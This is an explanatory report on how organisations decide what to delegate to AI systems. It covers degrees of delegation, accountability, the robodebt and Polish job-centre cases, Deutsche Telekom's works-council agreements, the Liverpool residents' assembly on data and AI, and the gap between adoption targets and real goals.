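# How organisations decide which tasks and decisions to delegate to AI systems

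## What an organisation hands over when it delegates to AI

When an organisation delegates to AI, it gives an AI system a task to carry out or a decision to make, and stays answerable for the result. A bank delegates when it uses a model to estimate which applicants will repay a loan, and a government department delegates when its software cancels a benefit. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps using tools, with limited human involvement. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) describes One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026.

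The word "delegation" carries assumptions from its use between people. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish delegation from merely splitting a job into parts, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, and so has to settle who accounts for the outcome. An AI system cannot fill all of that role. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, note that an algorithm is not a legal subject and so cannot receive legal authority as a human deputy can. They use the word in a practical sense, to mean that people set an objective and supply data, and the system uses these to generate predictions, recommendations or actions.

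### Tasks, decisions and the right to decide

Suppose a council gives small grants to residents in hardship. A cleaner whose hours vary from week to week asks for £400 to replace a broken cooker and sends a form, three months of bank statements and a letter.

When a woman writes to her council to ask for a grant, someone has to read the letter, work out her income and check that she lives in the area. Each of these is a task, a piece of work with an output. Paying or refusing the grant is a decision, a choice that commits the organisation or changes someone's position. The decision right is the recognised authority to make that choice. The council might give this right to any grants officer for sums up to £500, and to a manager for larger sums.

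AI can be used at any of these points. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, lists five ways a system can take part: it can make a decision, recommend one, support the decision-maker with the relevant law and policy, provide a summary or preliminary assessment, or automate some of the fact-finding. In the cleaner's case, AI might extract her income from the bank statements, summarise her letter, score her need from 0 to 100, recommend an answer, or refuse her.

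The line between task and decision is less clear than the definitions suggest, even for seemingly clerical work such as calculating an income. For someone with irregular hours, the result depends on the period over which the council averages her pay, and one busy month might put her over the limit. Whoever picked the period made part of the decision, perhaps long before she applied. Similarly, if the council closes every application that scores below 40, giving an application a score below 40 amounts to refusing it.

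Sebastian and colleagues treat a decision as a set of activities rather than a single moment of choice. Somebody frames the problem, somebody acts on it, and somebody learns from the outcome. On that view, the council's staff framed the cleaner's case when they defined hardship and set the income limit, even if software later sends the refusal.

### Four degrees of delegation

The degree of delegation is how far an organisation hands over a task or decision. An organisation could delegate the grant decision to any of four degrees.

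| Degree | The hardship grant |
|---|---|
| A person alone | An officer reads the form, statements and letter, and decides. |
| AI advises | AI summarises the letter, scores the application or recommends an answer. The officer decides. |
| AI acts after approval | AI prepares the refusal, the letter and the entry in the records. Nothing takes effect until the officer agrees. |
| AI acts within set limits | AI refuses applications from outside the area and pays clear cases up to £200. It passes everything else to an officer. |

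The degree of delegation usually applies to a single task or decision rather than a whole system. A council that uses AI only to advise on grants may still delegate the summarising of applications completely. The mix is even clearer with agents. A grants agent, for example, might search the council's own records freely, need approval before it emails an applicant, and have no authority to pay anyone.

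The step from advice to action matters most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences, and that it removes a chance to review the action beforehand. The paper is about far larger dangers than a refused grant, but its reasoning also applies here. Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish drafting an email, which is easy to undo, from sending it. A system's technical access may also exceed its authorisation. If the grants agent holds a login that can release payments, an instruction to prepare drafts only is a weak limit.

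*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out another scale, with five levels defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver corresponds roughly to the third degree in the table and the observer to the fourth. The paper's main argument is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. A better model is therefore not in itself a reason to move the cleaner's application down the table. The scale describes only the relation between an agent and its user, so it leaves out the cleaner, who is neither but is the person most affected by the choice of level.

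### When advice becomes the decision

Officially, an officer who receives a score is taking advice, even if they almost always follow it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, describes a scoring system that the government introduced in 2014 in job centres across almost 350 towns and cities. The system used 24 data points to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could accept or refuse the result, but early statistics indicated that they overrode it in just under 1 case in 100.

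That figure proves little by itself, because a careful clerk would override a score that was right 99 times in 100 about that often. But the job centres did not rate the system that highly. In an official evaluation, 44% of them found profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. According to Niklas, clerks agreed with the score mostly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and also because they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In many areas the computer in effect made the final decision, while elsewhere staff treated its result as one part of a broader diagnosis. The degree of delegation therefore varied between towns, even though they all used the same software and their clerks had the same option to override it.

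*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, which is the decision right on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. This applies to summaries as well as scores. If an AI summary of the cleaner's letter leaves out that her son needs a special diet, the officer, who still has full formal authority, may refuse her without knowing the one fact that mattered.

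A practical test is to ask what the officer would need in order to give a different answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that a useful reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. If an officer has two minutes, sees only the score and must justify any departure from it, the council would do better to treat the decision as delegated, whatever its procedures call it. Whether the law counts such a score as a decision is a separate question, as is how well human review works when an organisation takes it seriously.

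### Why responsibility does not pass to the system

An organisation can give an AI system real authority without meaning to, but it cannot transfer the blame to it. One reason, according to Caetano and colleagues, is that nobody can discipline or dismiss an AI system. Somebody might switch it off, but the system would not feel the consequences or take responsibility.

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code also bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that another person or company was at fault. The rule does not specify how a court would divide the blame between, say, a council and its software supplier.

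Inside an organisation, the usual danger is that everybody expects somebody else to take responsibility. Caetano and colleagues expect managers to feel unequipped to take responsibility for a system they do not understand, and developers to see no reason to take responsibility for a line of business they do not know. When the system is bought in, it is also unclear how much responsibility lies with the supplier, though the public will probably still hold the buyer responsible. The report cites Australia's royal commission on banking, which examined at least two cases where errors in automated systems kept harming customers for a significant period because no accountable person noticed or took adequate action.

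The common remedy is an accountable owner, a named person who answers for what an AI system does in a given use. One New Zealand does not deploy an AI agent without such an owner. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide advises that any legal authority to automate a decision should name the position ultimately responsible for it, and warns agencies that they still carry the risks when they hire an outside provider.

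### How human and automated decisions fail differently

Naming an owner helps only if the owner can see what is going wrong, and most organisations built their checks for decisions made by people. Caetano and colleagues describe how authority is normally passed down. A board sets the strategy, managers turn it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules, using discretion in cases the rules don't cover. Compliance staff and auditors then check the work, often after a delay and often from a small sample. When AI decides, developers translate the managers' objective into a precise target, and the system learns its own rules from data and applies them without anyone in the chain meeting the applicant.

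As a result, a single mistake can affect more people. If one of the council's ten officers misunderstands how to treat irregular pay, roughly a tenth of the applicants with irregular pay get a wrong answer, and a colleague may notice that two similar applicants got different ones. If the system contains the same mistake, every applicant with irregular pay gets a wrong answer, possibly on the same day, and the mistake is harder to notice because the answers are consistent.

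The other consequence is that the organisation loses the person who notices an odd case. In Caetano and colleagues' example, a bank manager who sees an implausible income on a loan form asks the applicant about it, but an automated system checks the income only if somebody has specified that check. Staff can also depart from a standard process when they see that it is producing an absurd result.

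Both failures appear in the Australian scheme known as robodebt, which Caetano and colleagues use as a case study. Officials had long matched tax records against welfare records to find possible overpayments, and a person looked into some of the mismatches. From 2015 a new system sent letters based on the match alone, and raised a debt against anyone who did not reply. It treated income as if people had earned it evenly over the year, which officials knew was often untrue. People with irregular earnings, like the cleaner, suffered most. The government eventually agreed to repay more than A$750 million and to cancel over A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts. The software worked as specified, but people had chosen the false assumption and removed the step at which someone might have caught it.

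Human deciders are not necessarily safer. Caetano and colleagues acknowledge ample evidence of bias and inconsistency in human decisions, and a machine does not get tired or act from self-interest. Part of their contrast between humans and machines is also out of date. They wrote in March 2022, chiefly about models that turn rows of data into scores, and held that machines lack common sense. A current language model can read the cleaner's letter and may well flag her income as odd. The argument about replication holds up better, because an organisation that runs one model on every application also repeats that model's blind spots each time.

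### Delegation by default

So far the council has chosen how much to delegate, but AI often comes to influence who gets a grant without the council ever deciding that it should. An officer with a backlog starts pasting applicants' letters into a chatbot for summaries. The supplier of the case-management software adds a "suggested outcome" box in an update. Officers read the suggestions closely for a month, find them sensible, and by the spring are accepting them with little checking.

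Caetano and colleagues describe two habits that contribute to this. "Domain creep" is the reuse of a system in a setting that feels similar to the one it was built for, often because managers are keen to roll out something that worked. "Off-the-shelving" is undue trust in a purchased tool, where the buyer assumes the supplier has dealt with the difficult questions. Success can have the same effect. At One New Zealand, marketing teams began by using agents to create content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from end to end. Sebastian and colleagues say this shift raises new questions of governance and accountability.

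The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the best-documented case, which involved no new technology. Australian jobseekers lost their income support for repeatedly missing obligations such as appointments. Under the law until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to each person's failure. They did not consider this question, and the software kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded the failure. The cancellations affected 964 people.

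According to the Ombudsman, the department's policy team thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the amendment implied. Quality checks mainly covered the content of individual decisions, and neither agency tested whether the software still matched the law. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. An organisation that reviews only new AI purchases would have missed this problem, because nobody had bought or altered any software.

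### The questions a deliberate process answers

An organisation can avoid drifting into delegation by settling four questions and writing down the answers. The first is what the AI is for. The council might want faster answers for applicants or lower costs, and the two aims favour different systems. The second is which decisions to reserve, meaning that a law or the organisation itself says a person must make them. The council might reserve refusals because the law requires it or because it thinks a person in hardship is owed a human answer. The third is who might be excluded, such as applicants with irregular pay or people who cannot use an online form. The fourth is what rules follow from these answers.

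The answers constrain one another. If the council reserves refusals for officers, it has to give them enough time to disagree with the score, which uses up some of the savings it hoped for. If it finds that the system misjudges irregular incomes, it may have to limit what it uses the system for. The final rules could be short: AI may summarise any application and may pay clear cases up to £200, only an officer who has read the applicant's own letter may refuse, anyone may apply by telephone, and the head of the grants team is accountable for all of it.

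## Who takes part in the decision

Participation is the involvement of staff or affected people in decisions about what to delegate to AI. An affected person is anyone whose work, service or rights change because of the use of AI, whether or not they use the system. The council's rules on hardship grants, for example, determine whether the cleaner hears from a person or a program, and how long an officer has to read her letter. The head of the grants team could have written those rules with the software supplier in an afternoon, without asking the cleaner or the officers.

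### Information, consultation and co-determination

Organisations that promise to "involve" people often do not say what happens if those people object. A simple test is whether the organisation can go ahead if the participants say no.

*Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of participation at work. With information, management has to tell workers or their representatives about its decisions. With consultation, they can also give their views, which management may adopt or ignore. With co-determination, management cannot decide without their consent. Workers take part in the decision only with co-determination. A council that asks its officers to comment on a plan is consulting them, even if it rewrites the whole plan as a result, because it could have ignored their comments.

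A veto may cover only part of a decision. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them to their employer. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council co-determination over technical equipment that could monitor employees' conduct or performance. This covers a lot of workplace software, since most of it records who did what and when. But the section does not give the council a vote on how the company treats its customers. If a German employer wanted AI to refuse customers' refund requests, the council could contest the logging of staff activity more easily than the refusals.

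Germany is unusual in going this far. According to Haipeter and colleagues, most European countries with legal participation rights guarantee only information and consultation. European works councils, which represent a company's employees across several countries, also have only these rights.

### Whose voice counts as participation

Four groups with different interests might take part. Staff know the work and may lose some of it to the system. Their elected representatives can bargain for them and may have legal rights, but they answer to employees, not customers. Service users are affected by the results, and some public bodies consult them through standing groups, such as Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients. The wider public pays for public services and may need them one day, but most people know little about any particular service.

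One group cannot reliably speak for another, so a council that consults only its officers may not learn what other groups want. The grants officers might want a person to decide every refusal, partly because refusing applications is their job. The cleaner might prefer a same-day answer, or might care only about being able to phone someone if the answer is wrong.

### Deutsche Telekom's AI Manifesto

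Haipeter and colleagues describe how employees' representatives at Deutsche Telekom gained unusually strong rights over AI. The former state telecommunications company had more than 90,000 employees in Germany in 2022. Its 27-member group works council negotiates with management about IT systems used across the company. On 21 October 2022 the two sides signed the *KI Manifest* (AI Manifesto), which covers both new AI systems and those already in use.

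The Manifesto's central rule is that only people may draw conclusions about personnel that have legal effects on employees or affect them in a similarly serious way. AI may therefore suggest whom to promote, but a person has to decide. Employees indirectly affected by a system's conclusions about them can ask the people responsible to review the result. The Manifesto also rules out using AI to analyse employees' emotions, assign them character traits, or infer their political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation.

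Management has to give the works council a profile of each system that affects employees, and Haipeter and colleagues report that this process starts as early as possible. The profile lists the data sources, the plans for evaluation, a proposed risk class with reasons, and how far the system may draw conclusions on its own. The representatives therefore learn the intended degree of delegation before the launch, when it is still easy to change. After the launch, they can demand an extra check if there are signs that someone is using the system in breach of the agreement or that it is developing in the wrong direction.

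A joint expert group examines high-risk systems. Management and the works council each appoint four permanent members, and each side has to vote as a block, so neither side can win a vote by persuading one of the other's members. Either side can call on the group when they disagree about a system's risk. The group only makes recommendations, but the works council has a veto under the law and related company agreements on IT. These agreements sort AI systems into five levels of potential harm. The highest level covers systems that could monitor employees' behaviour or performance with consequences for their pay, and management cannot introduce such a system without the works council's consent.

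| Who objects at Telekom | What they can do | Can management go ahead anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| An individual employee | Ask for a review of a result | Yes, after the review |
| The joint expert group | Recommend a course of action | Yes |
| The group works council, on a system that could monitor staff | Withhold consent | No |
| The European works council | Discuss and advise | Yes |

Members of the works council told the researchers that they had rarely used the veto, and that when they had, it was often because of a misunderstanding. That could mean that managers drop unacceptable ideas before proposing them, or that the works council seldom resists. The study, which relies on company agreements and interviews with works council members, cannot show which explanation is right. Haipeter and colleagues also say that the rules were still in a learning phase a year after the signing. The study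 is good evidence of what the two sides agreed, but the researchers did not measure whether employees received better decisions.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. Nearly 80% of Telekom's workforce belonged to a union, the works council had strong legal rights, and the two sides were used to cooperating. Telekom also develops AI tools itself, and representatives have more influence over systems their company builds than over those it buys. Management benefited too, because it had previously had to negotiate a separate agreement with the works council for each new digital tool. A general set of rules now applies to all of them, and the two sides negotiate only about systems that depart from it.

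### What happened at Telekom next

The Manifesto's central rule was soon tested in practice when Telekom introduced Eightfold, an AI system for recruitment. Bargmann (2025) describes the introduction in *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement*, a portrait for the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation. Telekom had about 4,000 vacancies in 2024. Recruiters needed six working days to draw up a shortlist and about forty more to choose someone, by which time some applicants might have gone elsewhere. Eightfold scores how well each candidate matches a job and recommends the best matches.

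The two sides held 20 days of negotiations, starting in summer 2023, and signed a pilot agreement in early 2024. Under the agreement, the system compares candidates on job title, experience, education and skills. The system also holds data such as age, sex and disability, but may not use this data for matching. Recruiters make the final choice and apply any local rules that favour internal candidates, women or disabled people.

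The negotiators agreed on most of the content but argued over inspection. The works council wanted its own login so that it could check the system directly. Management replied that works councils that already had such logins hardly used them. Bargmann partly agrees with management, since many representatives still lack the necessary IT skills.

The recruiters' final say may have little effect. Giovanni Suriano, who chairs the works council's IT committee, told Bargmann that recruiters were working in the old and new systems at once while management's efficiency targets stayed the same. He feared that they might accept the AI's suggestions without checking them, much as hurried clerks did in the Polish job centres.

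The agreement covers only a pilot, and management has to evaluate the results and negotiate again with the works council before it can use Eightfold permanently. In principle, the council could then demand the system's removal. Bargmann doubts that it would succeed if the dispute went to a conciliation board, because the system would by then be so large and embedded. The right to refuse is therefore probably most useful before a pilot begins.

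Bargmann reports that the joint expert group had checked five AI applications by September 2025. Two months later, a Deutsche Telekom staff survey found that 53% of employees regularly used AI at work, up 9 percentage points from May. These figures suggest that a joint group cannot examine every use, and that the general rules have to cover most uses. They do not prove that oversight has fallen behind, because one approved chatbot could account for much of the use.

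The Manifesto applies only in Germany, and management sees no need to extend it to the rest of Europe, where the company's European works council can only advise. Bargmann warns that international companies can exploit this difference by testing a system abroad, rolling it out worldwide and then telling German representatives that special rules are no longer feasible.

### Why most works councils act late

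Telekom is unusual even in Germany. Haipeter and colleagues reviewed earlier research on works councils and digital technology. Most of the studies found that councils react to projects instead of shaping them, trying to limit job losses and monitoring after management has chosen a system. Kuhlmann and Voskamp (2019) studied mechanical engineering firms and found that employee representatives were unsettled and overwhelmed, especially in smaller companies, because they lacked resources and technical skills and management did not involve them. In a survey for the metalworkers' union IG Metall, only a minority of works councils learned about change projects early and took part in them.

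Bahnmüller and colleagues (2023), also in the review, found that works councils stayed reactive partly because they thought it worked, since they could still negotiate over jobs and performance monitoring. They may be right about those issues, but a works council that gets involved after the system is bought has little influence over what the system is for or which decisions it makes. Most of this research concerns digital technology in general and dates from before AI agents came into use.

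Even large, wealthy companies do not always involve employee representatives early. In 2023 Siemens still had no general agreement on AI, and its works council was responding to systems after the company had introduced them, though it had begun to describe each one on an "AI card". IBM's German works council had reached an agreement in 2020. Before that, council members, personnel staff, IT specialists and representatives of severely disabled employees had attended a series of workshops together, where they learned how AI works and collected topics for the agreement.

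IG Metall tried to make works councils more active through its "Arbeit 2020" (Work 2020) project, aimed mainly at smaller companies. Outside consultants and union officials ran up to ten workshops in each company. Participants worked with employees to map the digital technology in their workplace, identified the main problems, such as threats to jobs or gaps in training, and then negotiated with management. Nearly 100 companies took part, and around 20 reached an agreement.

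About one in five of the companies reached an agreement, after considerable outside help. The project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have done so anyway, and some works councils may have gained skills without signing anything. The agreements mostly gave works councils procedural rights, such as a right to take part in future digital projects, and set few limits on the technology itself. Such rights still apply when management chooses its next tool, whereas rules about a particular tool soon go out of date, so the result is stronger than it looks.

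### The Liverpool residents' assembly

Works councils represent employees, but an assembly held in March 2025 in the Liverpool City Region, in north-west England, consulted the wider public. The Civic Data Cooperative, a University of Liverpool programme, organised it with money from the Combined Authority, a joint body of the region's councils. According to the cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation* (2025), 59 residents met for four days to draw up principles for trustworthy and beneficial uses of data and AI.

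*Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (Beckett and Fryer-Smith, 2025) describes an assembly whose organisers recruited members by lottery. It reports that invitations went to 21,000 households, although a later passage gives the number as 10,000. From those who replied, the recruiters selected a group that broadly matched the region in age, sex, ethnicity, disability, education and council area. The assembly met on Thursdays and Fridays, which was difficult for many people with jobs, but it paid participants and covered their travel costs. People who knew nothing about AI were the hardest to attract. Only five people who had never heard of it replied, and four of them declined to attend.

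The residents spent two days learning and two days deliberating. They heard from the health service, the Combined Authority and the university, looked at local projects, and discussed benefits and harms in small groups. By the last day they had written about 80 draft principles. The chair merged these into 22, and each resident ranked them. The organisers then worked with residents and partner organisations to refine the results into a final charter of 11 principles. The charter calls for named responsibility for each project, a public register of data and AI projects, the involvement of affected communities, and an independent review of how organisations use the charter at least every two years. None of the principles reserves a particular decision for people.

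Participants thought highly of the process, and 51 of the 52 surveyed agreed that everyone had had their say. Beckett and Fryer-Smith also judged it well run, but found that it leaned towards optimism about AI. The first day concentrated on AI's benefits. The second was meant to balance this, but only half the tables discussed harms in any depth, and at least one facilitator encouraged a table to be positive. Of the 28 residents whose views the evaluators tracked, 14 became more positive about AI's effect on society and 3 became more negative. Some of this shift may simply reflect what residents learned, but nobody can tell how much, because they all attended the same programme, which organisations keen to use AI had helped to arrange.

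The charter's effect is less clear. Rempel (2026), in *The Community Charter on Data and AI*, reports that the regional health board, the university and the Combined Authority have ratified the charter. According to the University of Liverpool's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter*, the signatories promised to use it when they approve and set up large data and AI projects. The Civic Data Cooperative's *Launching LCR Data and AI Charter* quotes the region's cabinet member for innovation, who said at the launch in July 2025 that work on this had "already begun". HDR UK's *Liverpool City Region Civic Data Cooperative* mentions that the charter's principles will govern a shared data platform that is still in development.

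These accounts show signs of adoption, but none names a project that an organisation changed or stopped because of the charter. Beckett and Fryer-Smith saw early evidence that some organisations might pick the parts they liked and add them to their own procedures. The Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter guide for data professionals* (2025) makes entry in the public register mandatory and provides a form whose questions include who might suffer harm and how they can appeal. However, no outside body enforces the charter. The organiser's programme funding runs out in 2026, although the University of Liverpool's *Civic Data Cooperative (CDC)* says the charter will remain central to its successors' work.

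The assembly was unusually thorough, but it counts as a consultation because organisations could go ahead with a project even if the residents said no. The bodies that signed the charter were largely those that had convened the assembly.

### Why include affected people at all

One argument for involving people who do the work or depend on the service is that they know things that managers and developers do not. Florian Haggenmiller of the services union ver.di gave Bargmann an example from recruitment. Employers often ask for far higher qualifications than a job needs, and applicants then repeat the advertisement's wording in their applications. A system that compares the two documents may find an excellent match even though both are exaggerated.

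An applicant can explain why three months of bank statements give a misleading picture of a cleaner's income without being able to define machine learning. The usual objection to involving participants, that they lack expertise, is stronger when they have to judge a technical safeguard. After four days in Liverpool, only about 7 of 31 residents gave a reasonable definition of AI. The evaluators also doubted that residents had a good understanding of the Five Safes, a British framework for handling sensitive data that the charter requires organisations to follow. In Germany, works councils can bring in an outside AI expert to help them judge such safeguards, and employers have to pay for council members' training.

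Managers may lack expertise too. Suriano said that Telekom did not always know what it was buying. Management sometimes told the works council that a change was technically impossible, but the supplier turned out to offer the feature in a different licence package.

The knowledge argument is a stronger reason to ask people about a specific system than to ask them for general principles. Residents in Liverpool saw charters from elsewhere before they finished their own, and some worried that the group was relying on those examples too much. The evaluators found that the final text went further than the examples on accountability and oversight. Still, an organisation could have written much of it without an assembly. An officer who has spent ten years reading hardship applications could contribute knowledge that the organisation would find much harder to get elsewhere.

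A second argument is that a decision is more legitimate if the people subject to it had a fair chance to influence it. Rempel describes the Liverpool charter as an "actionable social license", meaning public permission for organisations to use data in certain ways. But 59 people cannot give permission on behalf of a region, however carefully the organisers choose them. Their views are still useful because they can show what residents might think after learning about the subject. There is no good evidence of how other residents see the charter, because only three people answered the survey after its launch.

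Legitimacy also depends on whether consultation can affect the decision. If the organisation has already signed the contract, consultation can change little, and people who notice this may trust the organisation less than if it had never consulted them. In the final survey of the Liverpool participants, 25 of 31 expected their principles to have an impact, though some doubted that anyone would monitor compliance. To show that the principles had an impact, the signatories will eventually need to point to a project that turned out differently because of them.

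The argument from fairness is that people whom a decision may harm deserve a say in it, regardless of what they know or whether anyone later accepts the decision. If the council saves money by automating refusals, the savings go to its budget, while mistakes harm applicants and officers may lose their jobs.

Critics reply that such people will argue for their own interests, which is often true. Bargmann notes that leaving the final hiring decision to people also protects the jobs of those who make it. But the employer and the supplier have interests too. Eightfold, for example, advertises 80% faster hiring at half the cost. The fairness argument is that everyone's interests should be heard, so the participants' self-interest is a weak objection to it.

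The more serious worry is that the negotiators may agree on something that harms people who are absent. Outside applicants took no part in the Eightfold negotiations. The two sides restricted the system to four criteria to prevent discrimination and to keep control of what it learns. These aims are sensible, but Bargmann expects the criteria to filter out capable people who are changing careers, because their past jobs and formal skills do not match the post. It is reasonable for a works council to represent employees, but a company that wants to hear from applicants has to ask them separately.

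The time and work involved may put off even those who accept all these arguments. Telekom negotiated from summer 2023 to early 2024 over a single pilot. In Liverpool, work on the assembly began in September 2024 and the charter appeared in July 2025. Two people did most of the preparation. The team found a stand-in to cover an unexpected absence, but the evaluators thought a longer absence might have made it hard to deliver the assembly as planned. Few organisations would do this much work for a tool that summarises meetings. Telekom's standing rules reduce the work by exempting low-risk systems from negotiation. A small council could also limit the work by asking five officers and ten recent applicants about a planned system before it invites bids.

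### Participation without power

An organisation can also invite many more people to take part without giving any of them influence. This can leave participants worse off, because they have given up their time and the organisation can now answer complaints by pointing to the consultation. Residents in Liverpool were concerned that imbalances of power would prevent communities from benefiting, and Rempel identifies this as one of the three main themes of their discussions.

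Officials running the robodebt scheme already knew that its assumption that people earned the same amount throughout the year was often false, so a panel of welfare recipients could have told them little on that point. Recipients had no way to stop the debt letters. Adding them to an advisory group would have helped only if somebody had been obliged to act on what they said.

Haipeter and colleagues attribute the difference between companies to the sources of power workers can draw on. These include a strong position in the labour market, high union membership, legal rights, and the ability to shape how others see a technology. Telekom's employees had several of these. People who apply for hardship grants have hardly any, even when they are invited to a workshop, because they cannot strike, rarely know one another, and in most cases deal with the council only briefly.

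Not every participant needs a veto. If ten applicants could block a system, they might deny hundreds of others a faster answer, even though nobody elected them. Some Liverpool stakeholders worried beforehand that residents would write an overcautious charter, but the residents did not. Informing or consulting people can also make a difference. A public register lets journalists and campaigners find a project that its owners would rather not discuss, and a staff survey may reveal a fault that managers are glad to fix.

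An organisation that keeps the final say can still limit its own freedom. It can consult before it chooses a supplier, publish its reasons for rejecting a proposal, and state in advance what result would end a pilot. The Telekom agreement, with its new negotiation after the pilot, and the Liverpool charter, with its review every two years, set similar limits. Such commitments fall short of co-determination, but they make it harder for an organisation to ignore people without anyone noticing.

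### What employers and unions now want

Neither side in these German cases is trying to keep AI out of the workplace. Telekom's management wants uniform processes across the group and fewer separate negotiations. In a briefing from its Digital X event, Deutsche Telekom quotes a speaker who argued that a person need not follow every step an AI agent takes, as long as the company sets the important points at which people are responsible for results. Haipeter and colleagues describe disputes elsewhere in which employers tried to reduce what the works council could negotiate about by counting only self-learning systems as AI.

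Ver.di accepts AI in recruitment if people interpret the results, and Haggenmiller called the Eightfold agreement a good example. He also wants the law to regulate AI and companies to spend part of their gains from it on training and better working conditions. People close to IG Metall are more concerned with when works councils get involved. In his analysis of the union's survey, Gerst (2020) called their late involvement "disastrous" because he thought only a more active role could protect jobs in the long run.

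In October, trend's *Deutsche Telekom will durch KI Milliarden sparen* (2026) reported that the company expects AI to reduce its costs by €1.1 billion in 2027 and by €2.5 billion by 2030, compared with 2023 and before counting what it spends on the technology. The Manifesto does not settle how many jobs will be lost to those savings. Ver.di addressed job losses separately, in pay negotiations for about 60,000 employees. The resulting agreement rules out redundancy dismissals until the end of 2028, according to osna.fm's *Telekom Reaches Wage Deal with Verdi*.

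## Deciding what AI is for

Consulting grants officers about AI achieves little if nobody can tell them what the council hopes to gain from using AI. "We want to use AI" is a poor answer because people can agree to it while wanting different things.

### Goals, uses and adoption targets

A goal is a change an organisation wants, such as shorter waits for people who phone about a hardship grant. A use is a job it gives to AI, such as drafting replies to emails so that staff have more time to answer the phone. An adoption target is a level of use it expects from staff, such as everyone using the tool at least once a week.

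The council could achieve any one of three outcomes without the other two: staff using the tool, the tool drafting the replies, and callers getting through sooner. In theory, all three happen together.

| What happens at the council | Shorter waits? | AI drafts replies? | Everyone uses the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff use the tool every week, but only to tidy up meeting notes. | No | No | Yes |
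| Two people on the email desk let AI draft every reply, but checking a draft takes as long as writing one. | No | Yes | No |
| The council rewrites a confusing letter, and a third fewer people need to phone. | Yes | No | No |

The council could easily miss the third possibility, because a team whose job is to find uses for AI has no reason to look at the letter.

Adoption is the easiest of the three to measure, since the software records who has logged in. The figure has some value, because a tool that nobody opens cannot shorten anyone's wait, and low use may mean that staff need training. But if the target is for everyone to use the tool, abandoning it always counts as failure, even when the tool isn't worth having. In the National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025), experts advise American agencies to assess how far AI helps to solve the problem they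 applied it to, ask employees for feedback, and then "adopt, refine, or abandon" it.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Software development provides unusually good evidence of how far a use of AI can succeed without achieving the goal behind it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

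The study covers three generations of tools: software that completes code as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together, these tools raised the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes, by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, but releases, which are finished versions for people to use, rose by only 30%. Lines of code rose the most, to about 17 times their previous number. The agents that work alongside a developer, considered separately, raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

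Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work that people still do once the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for too little of the other, with zero meaning not at all. Suppose, for example, that code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only about 26%.

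A software company could therefore call the same tools a huge success or a moderate one, depending on what it counted. If it counted the people using its products, it might see no success at all. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

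The study was not a randomised experiment, and developers may take up a new tool when they have a lot to build. To reduce that problem, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Their data largely excludes software that companies write for internal use, and they could judge quality only indirectly. A 30% rise in releases is also substantial.

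The exact figures probably don't apply to a grants office, but a similar bottleneck could easily occur there. If AI halves the time an officer needs to read an application but the council pays grants only on alternate Fridays, the cleaner may wait just as long for her cooker.

### Starting from what staff already do

Organisations can settle on a purpose for AI through a guided process, a set sequence of questions or exercises that leads a group to a decision, often with a facilitator. *Starting the AI Conversation* is the first of seven guides in the *Responsible AI Practical Toolkit* (2025). Oonagh Murphy, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed the toolkit over twelve months at Arts Council England, which distributes public money to the arts.

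The worksheet contains eleven questions for staff. The first questions cover whether they use AI at work, which tools they use and how. The next cover where AI could support their work, what excites and worries them about it, whether they would like to learn more, and what skills they could contribute. Two questions concern red lines: areas of work where the organisation should not use AI, and platforms or partners it should avoid. The last is about whom the organisation should look to for advice or leadership.

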